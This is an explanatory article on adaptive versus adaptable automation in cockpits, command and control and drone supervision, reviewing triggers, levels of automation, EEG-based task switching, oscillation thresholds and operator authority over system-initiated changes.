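# Adaptive versus adaptable automation, and who should decide how much a system explains

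## Who decides how much the machine does

Automation gives a machine work that a person used to do, and the division of work between them can change. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much it does during the work, whereas in adaptable automation only the human operator can make that change. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have examined both approaches for decades, mostly in cockpits, air traffic control and drone supervision. The same disagreement has since arisen over whether a system or its user should decide how much of its reasoning the system shows.

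Suppose a soldier is supervising several drones and a ground robot from one screen. One drone has detected a possible target, and the soldier has to zoom in and identify it. The ground robot has stopped at an obstacle and needs a new route. Then someone radios to ask for the position of an earlier target. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulator experiment with a very similar scene, using one aerial and one ground vehicle. Target-recognition software could identify targets for the soldier, but someone has to decide when it runs.

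With static automation, the designer decides in advance how much the machine does. The software runs for the whole mission, or from a preset moment, regardless of how the soldier is coping. An adaptive design turns the software on automatically when a trigger occurs. A trigger is an event or measurement that makes the system change its level of automation. In the experiment, the software came on only if the operator was noticing fewer than half of the icon changes on a map. In an adaptable design, the soldier switches the software on when the radio gets busy and off when it goes quiet.

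Participants noticed more map changes with the software than without it, and more in the adaptive condition than in the static one. The experiment had no adaptable condition, so it shows that changing the level of automation can help, but not whether the system or the user should change it.

If the system changes the level of automation, the operator may not see the change coming, but leaving the change to the operator gives them one more thing to do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat this as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army literature review, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) add that the extra task may fall on pilots who are already overtaxed.

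The terms are harder to apply to real equipment than to the example. Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static even though the pilot switches it on and off, because its level of automation stays the same until the pilot intervenes. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines adaptable automation as automation that a human can activate or adjust in real time, which includes an autopilot with an on-off switch. For any given system, it helps to check whether anything other than the operator can change the level during use.

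### Levels and functions

A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, and how far it may act without asking. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working at MIT on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, drew up the best-known scale in 1978. A later version appears in plain words in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard. From low to high, its ten steps are roughly these:

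1. The system gives no help.
2. It lays out every alternative.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It acts if the user approves.
6. It acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. It acts, then informs the user.
8. It acts, and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the user only if the system determines that this is necessary.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

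The most important difference for this subject is between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the machine needs the operator's approval to act, but at step 6 it acts unless the operator objects, so it will go ahead even if the operator is too busy with the radio to respond.

A single number also can't show which parts of a job a machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provided the framework that most later work uses. It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each. THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, automates much of the first three functions but leaves a human in control of carrying out the action.

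How much harm a machine's errors do depends heavily on which function it performs. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some participants saw only a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others saw a ranked list, the three best options, or a single recommendation. The recommendations were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than information alone did. Wrong recommendations of all three kinds reduced accuracy sharply, while participants who had only the information showed no such drop. The drop was larger with the 80 percent aid, which is consistent with people's tendency to stop checking an aid they rarely see fail. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo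 conclude that gathering and analysing information can be automated to a very high level, but that decisions in risky settings should be automated only to a moderate level.

Some researchers reject scales of automation levels altogether, objecting that they treat people and machines as interchangeable and assume a fixed division of work between them. The National Academies cite David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who defend the scales and reply that levels can and do change over time. On that view, a level describes one moment of use, and adaptive and adaptable automation are two ways of changing the level.

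### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that their current tasks take up. Too much or too little of it degrades performance. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes how underloaded operators turn into observers and become much worse at stepping in when the system fails. The usual measure is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which operators rate aspects of a task such as its mental demands, time pressure and frustration. Some experimenters also record heart rate, pupil size or electrical activity in the brain, which sensors can measure without interrupting the work.

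Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Endsley also devised the standard test, in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the operator about the current situation, and checks the answers against the actual state of the simulation. Hussein and Abbass note that this test cannot work in a real mission, because the questions interrupt the mission and nobody knows the right answers in advance. The experimenters in the drone simulation used a less disruptive method, putting yes-or-no questions in the radio messages.

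Trust is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the machine fails. Experimenters measure trust with questionnaires. They also observe reliance, which is what operators do with the machine's advice. Reliance can differ from trust, since a busy operator may accept advice without much believing in it.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort each decision by whether the machine was right and whether the operator followed its advice. This gives a hit rate, the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and a correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Neither is much use alone, since an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches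 how reliable the machine is in each situation.

### Starting a change and refusing one

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the choice between adaptive and adaptable systems as a matter of who is "in charge". That phrase covers two separate questions: who starts a change of level, and who may refuse it. A system can start every change and still leave the last word to the operator. The main arrangements look like this in the drone example:

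| Arrangement | Who starts a change | Who may refuse it | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system control | System | Nobody beforehand | The recogniser comes on when the soldier falls behind |
| System control with a veto | System | Operator, within a time limit | The recogniser comes on shortly unless the soldier cancels |
| System proposal with human consent | System | Operator; no answer means no change | The screen offers the recogniser and waits |
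| Human initiative | Operator | Normally nobody | The soldier switches the recogniser on |
| Mixed initiative | Either | Depends on rules set beforehand | The soldier normally chooses, but the system may step in during an attack |

A handoff is a change that passes a task between human and machine. It is voluntary if the human starts or confirms it and forced if the machine imposes it. A handoff that takes effect because a veto period ran out is hard to place in either category, since the operator has neither agreed nor objected.

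A system that proposes a change and waits for consent is also hard to classify. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count it as adaptive because the system chooses when to propose the change, yet nothing changes without the operator's consent, which is the appeal of adaptable automation. They recommend that designers begin with systems that either ask permission or accept an override, except for responses that protect the crew.

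*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, under which the automation takes no action without explicit approval. The reason pilots gave most often was control. But when time pressure or workload was high, or the task was less critical, they leaned toward management by exception, under which the automation may begin on its own. So the same pilot may want different arrangements within one flight.

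Sometimes there is no time to ask the operator. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) gives the example of a defence system facing an incoming missile. The operator can override the system up to a critical moment, after which it fires automatically. US fighter aircraft carry a system that takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but add that it may make pilots complacent.

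The machine can also block the human. The FAA standard advises against automation that can veto a user's action in a way the user cannot override, unless the user has too little time to decide. The standard holds that the user should stay in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail.

An operator can also give consent long before the change happens. Before a mission, the soldier might set a rule that the recogniser should turn on whenever three targets appear at once. Researchers have not agreed on what to call this. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe adaptable automation as letting the operator define such conditions during planning. Ten years later, in a paper with one author in common, Barnes and colleagues describe adaptive systems as working under a contract that the operator sets up before the mission. The arrangement is adaptive because the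 system starts the change at the moment it occurs, even though the operator consented in advance.

Mixed initiative combines the adaptive and adaptable approaches. Hussein and Abbass describe two ways to build it. In one, the operator sets the level in normal conditions, and the system takes over that choice only when time is very short. In the other, both remain active throughout, and a negotiation procedure settles any difference between the operator's preference and the software's recommendation. Either way, the designer has to write the rule that determines whose choice prevails, and Hussein and Abbass list how to combine the two components among the unsolved problems.

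An operator's right to refuse a change in automation appears to matter even when the system decides when to start one. *Teaming with Technology*, which compares findings across studies, reports that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload, and that trust is healthier when users can see the changes and override them quickly. Designers who favour system control therefore have a reason to keep the operator's veto.

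### The same question about information

An operator can hardly refuse a change sensibly without knowing what the machine is doing and why. Transparency is how much a system shows of its aims, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. Chen and colleagues divide it into three levels in their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which borrows its structure from Endsley:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its aims and the actions it proposes.
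- Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

For the stranded ground robot, Level 1 might be a proposed detour to the north. Level 2 would add that the southern road is blocked, and Level 3 that the detour will probably take ten minutes longer. The levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposal and its likely result, not the reasons. They also warn against treating transparency as a way to raise trust, since an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less.

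More transparency often helps. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a summary of experiments with the model, found that as transparency rose, operators performed better and rated the agent as more trustworthy. But everything on the screen takes time to read. In simulated convoy missions that Barnes and colleagues review, short explanations of an agent's route suggestions made operators less likely to misuse the automation, while superfluous information hurt their performance. Someone has to choose what the system shows because, as Miller (2014) concludes in *Delegation and transparency*, people cannot follow everything that automation does, and why, if it is to save them any mental work.

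As before, the designer, the user or the system can decide what information to show. The designer can fix it in advance, as in what *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) calls sequential transparency, where every user gets the same information in the same order for every decision. The user can ask for information, which the same paper calls demand-driven transparency. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues for systems that adjust the transparency level to the user's understanding and the demands of the task. Someone doing familiar work would see little more than the agent's current state, while someone doing unfamiliar work would also see reasons and projections.

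Sheridan's scale already included this choice. At step 8 the system tells the user what it has done only if the user asks, and at step 9 only if it determines that the user should know. An operator can in principle see that a machine has taken over a task, and object, but may have no sign that a warning was withheld. The option to ask is of little use to an operator who does not suspect there is anything to ask about.

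## Aid that switches on when the operator is overloaded, 1970s to 1990s

Adaptive automation began as a scheduling problem. In the mid-1970s William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, had a NASA grant to study aircraft whose computers could do many of the pilot's jobs. If the pilot and the computer can both deal with a fault in the fuel system, the work has to be assigned to one of them, and the best choice may change from minute to minute. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, modelled the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and two "servers", the pilot and the computer, work through them in order of priority. In the model, both servers make mistakes and communicate imperfectly with each other.

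Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, already had a rule for turning a server on and off when running it costs something and so does keeping customers waiting. Under certain assumptions, the cheapest policy needs only two numbers. The server starts when more than M customers are waiting and stops when the line shrinks to m. Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, adapted this rule to the cockpit by weighting each waiting event by its priority:

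N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c_K n_K

n₁ is the number of events waiting in the first aircraft subsystem, such as the engines, and c₁ is the penalty for delay in that subsystem. The computer turns on when N rises above M and turns off when N falls to m.

If running or switching the computer carried no penalty, the best policy would be to leave it on all the time. Chu and Rouse expected the pilot to be better at most tasks but sometimes short of time. They also had evidence that too little work does harm, since participants in an earlier experiment raised more false alarms when they had less to do. They therefore looked for thresholds that would keep the pilot busy about 70 percent of the time. In their simulation, the right value of M was 7 when events were rare and an autopilot was flying, but only 1 when events were frequent and the pilot was flying by hand.

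Chu and Rouse then tested the idea on eight engineering students, who flew a simulated Boeing 707 while watching six dials. When a pointer dropped, the student had to call up a checklist and work through it. Before the computer took over a dial, a label flashed for four seconds and the student could take the task instead, which made this system control with a veto. In some runs the autopilot could fail, leaving the student to fly by hand. One version of the aid kept M at 3 throughout. The other, which they called adaptive, lowered M to 1 while the student was flying by hand.

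In the runs with possible autopilot failures and frequent events, events waited an average of 19.0 seconds without aid, 15.5 seconds with the fixed threshold and 13.3 seconds with the changing one. Very long waits also became rarer. The aid reduced the effort students reported, but changing the threshold did not reduce it further. Chu and Rouse suggest that the lower threshold was seldom in force and that, when it was, students were too busy restoring the autopilot to notice the extra help.

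Both versions were adaptive by the definitions that later researchers settled on, because even the fixed threshold turned the computer on when work piled up. The experiment therefore shows that a better-tuned trigger helps, but not that adaptive automation outperforms static automation. The simulated computer also never made a mistake, and designers can't count on that in a real aircraft.

Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, described the computer as a backup decision maker that takes on work when the human has too much and gives it back when the load is acceptable. In 1988 Rouse named the general idea adaptive aiding. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, quote his definition, under which a system gives aid only when human performance needs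 support to meet the job's requirements.

Rouse also wrote that the aid will probably have to act first, because the human's "excess task demands have created a situation requiring aiding" (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*). De Greef and Arciszewski likewise expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of switching. This is the central argument for adaptive over adaptable automation. It is plausible, but the Illinois experiment did not test it, since no student could summon the computer.

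### The Pilot's Associate

Pilots were slow to accept the idea. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes Rouse's recollection that reactions in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987, Rouse found pilots positive but still conservative.

By then the idea had reached the Pilot's Associate, a US military programme to build a computer assistant for fighter pilots. Lockheed's version relied on a model of the pilot to decide when to adapt. Rouse, Geddes and Curry had proposed that such a model should estimate the pilot's current goals, likely next actions, performance, understanding of the situation and remaining mental capacity. Geddes represented intentions as scripts, familiar sequences of actions that serve a goal. For instance, if a pilot slows down and lowers the landing gear, the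 software can infer that the pilot intends to land and can prepare to help with the next steps.

Despite Rouse's argument for letting the aid act first, the programme normally required the pilot's consent. Its designers considered consent crucial for keeping pilots aware of the situation and getting them to accept the system. They envisaged the system acting without consent only where a failure to act would have immediate, dire consequences. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that asking for consent adds to the workload the system is supposed to reduce. They also admit that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and that most design advice came from "armchair" analysis.

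### How the loop works

An adaptive system repeats the same few steps for as long as the work lasts. Take a naval officer who has to identify the ships and aircraft on a screen, which is the setting de Greef and Arciszewski designed for:

1. The system measures something, such as how many unidentified aircraft are on the screen or how quickly the officer is dealing with them.
2. It estimates the officer's workload from those measurements.
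3. It compares the estimate with an upper and a lower threshold.
4. Above the upper threshold, it takes over some of the aircraft. Below the lower one, it hands some back.
5. It measures again, because the change in step 4 has altered the officer's workload.

The lower threshold guards against underload. If the thresholds are too close together, the system may keep passing the same work back and forth between operator and machine. This oscillation became one of the main objections to adaptive automation. De Greef and Arciszewski's system shifts responsibility for individual ships and aircraft between officer and machine, so it can make small adjustments without taking away a whole task.

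Step 2 is the hardest. Parasuraman and colleagues say a workload measure must be sensitive enough to register changes from moment to moment and must indicate which kind of mental work is causing the strain. A pilot struggling to read several displays may still have no trouble listening to the radio. A system that detects only "high workload" might take over the radio, which would help the pilot very little.

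### Choosing a trigger

The simplest triggers are critical events, where the system changes its level of automation when something specific happens in the mission, whatever state the operator is in. On US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, the commander sets rules before a battle. One rule might make the system prepare a missile when an enemy aircraft comes within a certain range, but leave a person to press the fire button. In another mode, for threats that leave no time for a person to act, the ship's defences act on their own. Commanders can check such rules in advance, and designers keep them few so that planners can understand their consequences. But the rules only cover events that someone foresaw, and they switch on the aid even when the operator is coping well.

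A trigger based on the operator's performance avoids that last problem, because the system helps only when results get worse. Many laboratory experiments measure performance with a secondary task, an extra job that shows how much attention the main job leaves over. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable in the field, where an artificial task would only get in the way. The main job is also hard to score when nobody knows the right answers during the mission. By the time a performance score has dropped, the operator has already made mistakes.

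Physiological signals, such as heart rate and brain activity, can be measured even when the operator isn't pressing any buttons. This is useful when people supervise automation, because they may think hard for minutes without visibly doing anything. But the body takes time to react, so the signals lag behind the workload. They can also show strain in someone who is performing well because they are working harder, and the aid then comes on unnecessarily. Parasuraman and colleagues also list practical obstacles, including electrical interference in cockpits, cost, and pilots' dislike of being monitored. Three decades later, Vogl and colleagues still describe such sensing as a promising addition to aircraft in which pilots often select the automated functions by hand.

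The system can also use a model of the operator to predict overload rather than detect it. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, two tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources. For example, reading a map is harder while steering by eye than while listening to a message. A system using this theory could automate one of two competing visual tasks and leave the radio to the pilot. Designers can prepare the model in advance, but its predictions are only as accurate as the theory, and a model of the average pilot will misjudge many individual pilots. Combat is especially hard to model because the enemy tries to be unpredictable.

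Hybrid triggers combine several of these methods so that one measurement can help interpret another. For example, a racing heart suggests overload if performance is falling, but suggests that the extra effort is helping if performance is good. De Greef and Arciszewski combine performance measures with a model of the load that the ships and aircraft on the screen impose. They add a separate trigger for critical events, such as an aircraft crossing a safety boundary while still unidentified. Waszkiewicz (2021) combined a performance score, a brain-wave index and NASA-TLX workload ratings for people performing simulated flight tasks. Hybrids are harder to calibrate, and their operators will probably find it harder to tell why the level of automation has just changed.

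### Switching a task by brain waves

The physiological trigger that researchers followed up most closely in these years came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used people's brain waves to switch a task between manual and automatic control. Electrodes on the scalp recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity, and a computer measured the strength, or power, of the activity in different frequency bands. Beta waves (13 to 22 cycles per second) tend to get stronger as people become more alert. Theta waves (4 to 8) tend to be stronger when attention is low, and alpha waves (8 to 13) tend to move in the opposite direction from beta. Pope and colleagues put the three together:

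engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose beta power is 12, alpha 14 and theta 10, in the equipment's units. The index is 12/24, or 0.5. If beta rises to 15 while alpha falls to 13 and theta rises to 12, the index becomes 15/25, or 0.6, and the computer treats the person as more engaged.

Freeman (1995) describes the loop in detail in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, which reports a larger replication. Participants used a joystick to correct the movements of a drifting target. The computer calculated the index from four electrodes, first over a 40-second baseline and then every two seconds. It took over the tracking when the index was rising, so that the participant only watched, and returned the task to the participant when the index was falling. Because manual tracking should raise engagement and watching should lower it, this negative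 feedback should keep engagement within a middle range, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

To test the index, the experimenters also reversed the feedback. With positive feedback, the participant took over the task when the index rose and the system took over when it fell, which should push engagement towards the extremes. If the index really measures engagement, negative feedback should produce frequent switches, and positive feedback should produce longer and more irregular spells in each mode. Of the formulas that Pope and colleagues tried, beta/(alpha + theta) showed this contrast best, though they had only six participants.

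Freeman tested 36 people, twelve with each of three formulas, and again only beta/(alpha + theta) consistently gave the expected pattern. Average tracking error was 11.07 with negative feedback and 12.03 with positive feedback, a difference of about 8 percent. Technical problems limited the performance data to 18 participants. Because the positive feedback loop was designed to work badly, the comparison doesn't show whether negative feedback is better than static automation.

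The switching rule was also flawed because it responded to whether the index was rising or falling and ignored its level. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) explain in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that a person could be far less engaged than usual and still have the task handed to the computer because the index had just risen slightly. A later version compared the index with each person's baseline average and switched the task according to whether the index was above or below it.

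### Does adaptive automation beat static automation?

Some of the earliest favourable evidence concerned boredom more than overload. People tend to stop checking reliable automation, and researchers wondered whether handing a task back to them for a while would counter this. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which a temporary return to manual control helped both pilots and non-pilots miss fewer failures. Repeated returns had longer-lasting benefits.

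Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, compared two ways of timing the return of an automated task to the operator. Participants monitored an automated engine display while tracking a target and managing fuel over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Participants in the other group took it over only if their monitoring had been poor. Both methods improved monitoring afterwards. This is good evidence for handing tasks back occasionally, but that can be done on a fixed schedule without measuring the operator.

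The drone simulation provides a more direct comparison. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 young adults each complete twelve five-minute missions, every one with 20 targets and seven stops by the ground robot. In the manual condition, the target-recognition software never came on. In the static condition, it came on for everyone halfway through. In the adaptive condition, the computer checked each operator's performance once, at the same halfway point, after four map changes. If the operator had noticed fewer than half of the changes, the software came on for the rest of the mission.

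| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between static and adaptive automation were statistically significant for noticing map changes and for workload, but not for the situation questions. Parasuraman and colleagues report the gain in noticing map changes as 54 percent in one passage and 34 percent in another. Their figures give a relative gain of about 35 percent, or 15 percentage points.

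They credit the gain to the way adaptive automation responds to each individual, but their own data make this hard to accept. The 16 participants each flew four adaptive missions, and in 60 of those 64 missions the same software came on at the same moment as in the static condition. The results were also the same when the analysis left out the few participants who had not needed the aid. So aiding only those who needed it can't account for the advantage, and the paper offers no other explanation. The experiment is much better evidence that the software helped than that it helped to trigger it adaptively.

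Prinzel and colleagues designed their 2001 experiment to isolate the effect of the trigger. This was especially important for the brain-wave loop because it switches tasks often, and frequent switching can help by itself. In one earlier study, six pilots tracked a target more accurately when the task switched between manual and automatic control every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60 seconds, even though the switches followed a fixed timetable. In another, nine participants also tracked better with the 15-second cycle but rated their workload higher, which suggests that they tracked better by working harder.

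The 2001 experiment divided 36 people into three groups. In the first, each person's own brain waves switched the tracking task. Each person in the second group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, regardless of their own brain waves. The third group received random sequences of a similar kind. The first group had lower tracking error and lower workload ratings than either of the others. Because the first two groups received the same switches, frequent switching alone cannot explain the difference between them.

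This is stronger evidence for adaptive automation than the drone experiment provides, because the first two groups differed only in whether the switches suited the person's state at the time. It doesn't show that the loop would work better than a well-planned fixed schedule, since the comparison groups' schedules were not designed to help them. The participants also couldn't switch the task themselves, an option that Bailey and colleagues later tested against brain-wave switching.

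## Unpredictability, oscillation and mode confusion: the objections of the 1990s

In 1994 Charles Billings, known for his work on cockpit automation at NASA, and David Woods of Ohio State University warned that adaptive automation, as it then stood, was "a potentially serious threat" to the pilot's authority. Prinzel, who was working on such systems himself, quotes the warning and took it seriously.

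Billings and Woods started from the automation already in aircraft, which had reduced pilots' involvement in their tasks and their situation awareness. Pilots were still responsible for the safety of the flight, and Billings and Woods held that pilots could not meet that responsibility without authority over the automation. Billings later wrote that this requires the pilot to be informed about the automation and able to monitor it, the automation to be predictable, and each to have information about the other's intent. Woods called automation "strong" if it acts on its own authority and "silent" if it gives no feedback about what it is doing. An adaptive system is strong by design, because it changes the division of work without waiting for an instruction, but the designer determines whether it is also silent.

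Researchers who favoured adaptive automation themselves worried that a system might keep switching a task back and forth. The case against system-initiated change therefore combines three objections: operators may not foresee a change, the system may oscillate, and operators may lose track of what the automation is doing. Evidence for one objection is not evidence for the others, and they call for different remedies.

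### Changes the operator can't foresee

Suppose an autopilot turns on when the pilot is overloaded and turns off when the load drops. A pilot who can't predict when this will happen has to keep checking whether it is on. If each check takes two seconds and the pilot makes one every twenty seconds, checking takes up a tenth of the pilot's time. The autopilot helps only if it saves more time than that.

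How much checking the pilot needs to do depends on the trigger. A naval commander who has set a rule about enemy aircraft within a certain range can see one approaching and know what the ship's system will do. Operators would have to know their own scores to foresee a performance trigger. A brain-wave trigger is even harder to foresee, because nobody can feel the ratio of their beta waves to their alpha and theta waves. The system may also respond differently to the same situation on two days because the pilot is more tired on one of them. Designers can't fully remove this unpredictability, since the main attraction of such triggers is that they respond to the person as well as the situation.

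A performance trigger may also respond wrongly to what the pilot is doing. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, point out that fighter pilots are there largely to handle the unexpected, so nobody can specify beforehand what efficient flying looks like. For example, a pilot evading a missile may have good reason to neglect the fuel gauges. Scallen and colleagues recommend a hybrid trigger, which should make fewer of these errors but is even harder to predict.

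The early experiments barely tested whether unpredictability does harm. In the drone simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, the target-recognition software came on at most once per mission, always at the same point, so there was little to predict. In the NASA experiment that gave some participants another person's sequence of switches, no participant knew when the next switch would come, so the experiment can't show how much better people would do if they knew.

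A broader review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins's *Adaptive Automation* (2020), found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. This is evidence against the claim that self-adjusting systems always leave people more confused, though O'Hara and Higgins describe the research on how operators cope with automation failures as limited.

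They also found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the kind of etiquette human crew members use with each other. A considerate copilot says "I'll take the radio" before taking it, and avoids interrupting during a difficult task. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend clear signals of when and why control is moving, and ample warning before the automation gives a task back. Such warnings make changes easier to foresee, but they delay the change and give a busy operator another message to take in.

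### How a system can switch endlessly

Oscillation can arise because the aid changes the very quantity that triggers it. Suppose a system estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 100. It switches the aid on when the load rises above H and off when the load falls below L, and the aid removes r units of load. Call the load without any aid D. With H = 70, L = 50, r = 30 and D = 75, this happens:

1. The load is 75, which is above 70, so the aid comes on.
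2. The load falls to 75 − 30 = 45.
3. This is below 50, so the aid goes off.
4. The load returns to 75, and the cycle starts again.

The operator's situation hasn't changed at all during this cycle. In general, the aid comes on if D is greater than H. It then goes off again if D − r is less than L, which is the same as D being less than L + r. So the system switches endlessly whenever

H < D < L + r

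In the example, that means any D between 70 and 80. If D is 65, the aid never comes on, and if D is 85, the load with aid is 55 and the aid stays on. No value of D can cause the cycle if L + r is no greater than H, or in other words if

H − L ≥ r

With H at 70 and r at 30, the designer has to set L at 40 or lower. When D is 75, the load with aid is still 45, which is now above the lower threshold, so the aid stays on.

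A gap of exactly r is enough only if D holds steady. With L at 40, the aid comes on when D rises above 70 and goes off when it falls below 70, so a demand that wavers between 69 and 71 will keep switching it. Lowering L to 30 prevents this by keeping the aid on until D falls below 60, but it also delays the return to manual control. If D falls only to 62, an operator who could manage alone keeps the aid and has a load of only 32, which may be low enough to cause boredom. The designer could instead widen the gap by raising H, but then help comes later.

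Scallen and colleagues also pointed out that taking back a task is itself work. Suppose that resuming manual control briefly adds 10 units of load. With H at 70, L at 40 and D at 65, the aid would normally stay off. But if a momentary spike in load turns it on, the load falls to 35 and the aid goes off. When the operator resumes control, the load jumps to 75 and the aid comes on again. Preventing this takes a gap between H and L of at least r plus the load added by resuming control, which is 40 here.

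Smaller steps also help, because a much narrower gap is enough if the aid removes only 10 units at a time. De Greef and Arciszewski's naval system can work this way, one ship or aircraft at a time. But a badly overloaded officer then needs several steps to get enough relief, and the system has to measure again between them.

Scallen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a "moratorium", or minimum time before a task may be reassigned. This limits how often the system switches but doesn't remove the cause of the switching. With a minimum of 60 seconds, the operator in the first example would alternate between a minute at 75 and a minute at 45. If demand jumped to 95 ten seconds after the aid went off, the operator would wait another 50 seconds for help. A designer could apply the minimum only to switching off, so that help always came at once, but the operator would still face a brief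 overload each time the aid went off too early.

The system could also measure the demands of the task instead of the operator's remaining load. A count of aircraft approaching a ship, for instance, stays the same whether a person or a computer is identifying them. If D is the trigger, a demand of 75 remains 75 after the aid comes on, so the aid stays on. The pilot-aiding system that Chu and Rouse simulated instead counted events waiting for attention. The computer shortened that queue by dealing with them, which is one reason the system needed separate thresholds for starting and stopping. A demand trigger still needs a gap between those thresholds, or some averaging, to cope with fluctuating demand, and either one slows its response. It also responds late or not at all when the trouble lies with the operator. For example, an exhausted officer struggling with four aircraft gets no help if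 the threshold is six.

### Do short cycles do any harm?

Scallen and colleagues feared that oscillation might badly disrupt performance, or irritate pilots so much that they would turn the system off. Earlier researchers had mostly used periods of ten minutes or more and found little sign of harm. But workload peaks in a tactical aircraft can be much shorter. In the Gulf War, the time over a target was often less than 30 seconds, and pilots handed off other tasks while they delivered their weapons.

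Scallen and colleagues therefore tested six pilots, with an average of about 3,700 flying hours, on much faster cycles. The pilots used a flight stick to bring a moving cursor back to a fixed target while managing fuel and watching lights and gauges. The tracking task alternated between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the display changed to show which was active. Each pilot completed nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of cycle length and tracking difficulty.

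The pilots tracked best with the 15-second cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second one. Cycle length made no difference to fuel management or monitoring over the trials as a whole. Pilots reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycle, which Scallen and colleagues interpret to mean that the better tracking took harder work. They call this difference in workload significant in their discussion, but it fell just short of the usual threshold in their tests (p = 0.06 for time pressure and 0.08 for effort).

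The better tracking probably had little to do with rapid switching itself. In the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, pilots tracked about equally well whatever the cycle length. Errors built up later in the manual period, and on the 15-second cycle the automation took over before that could happen. Because the manual and automatic periods were always equally long, the experiment can't separate the effects of frequent switching and short manual periods.

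There were some signs that switching caused problems. Three of the five pilots who fully answered the final questionnaire said they couldn't track at their best immediately after taking over, and pilots found the changes moderately distracting. In the first 15 seconds after returning to manual tracking, pilots also tended to manage fuel worse when the tracking was harder, though this result also fell just short of significance. Scallen and colleagues suggest automating fuel management for those moments, but this would give the pilot another change to follow.

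They conclude in their abstract that excessively short cycles disrupt performance, but their results hardly support this. Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994), in *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, had described the aim as finding acceptable minimum cycle times. The experiment didn't find one, since the pilots tracked best on its shortest cycle. Its cycles also followed a fixed timetable, whereas a system oscillating around a workload threshold would switch at irregular, and probably bad, times. Opinion nonetheless turned against frequent cycling as a way to share work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls it a problematic long-term strategy because of the drawbacks of handing tasks over.

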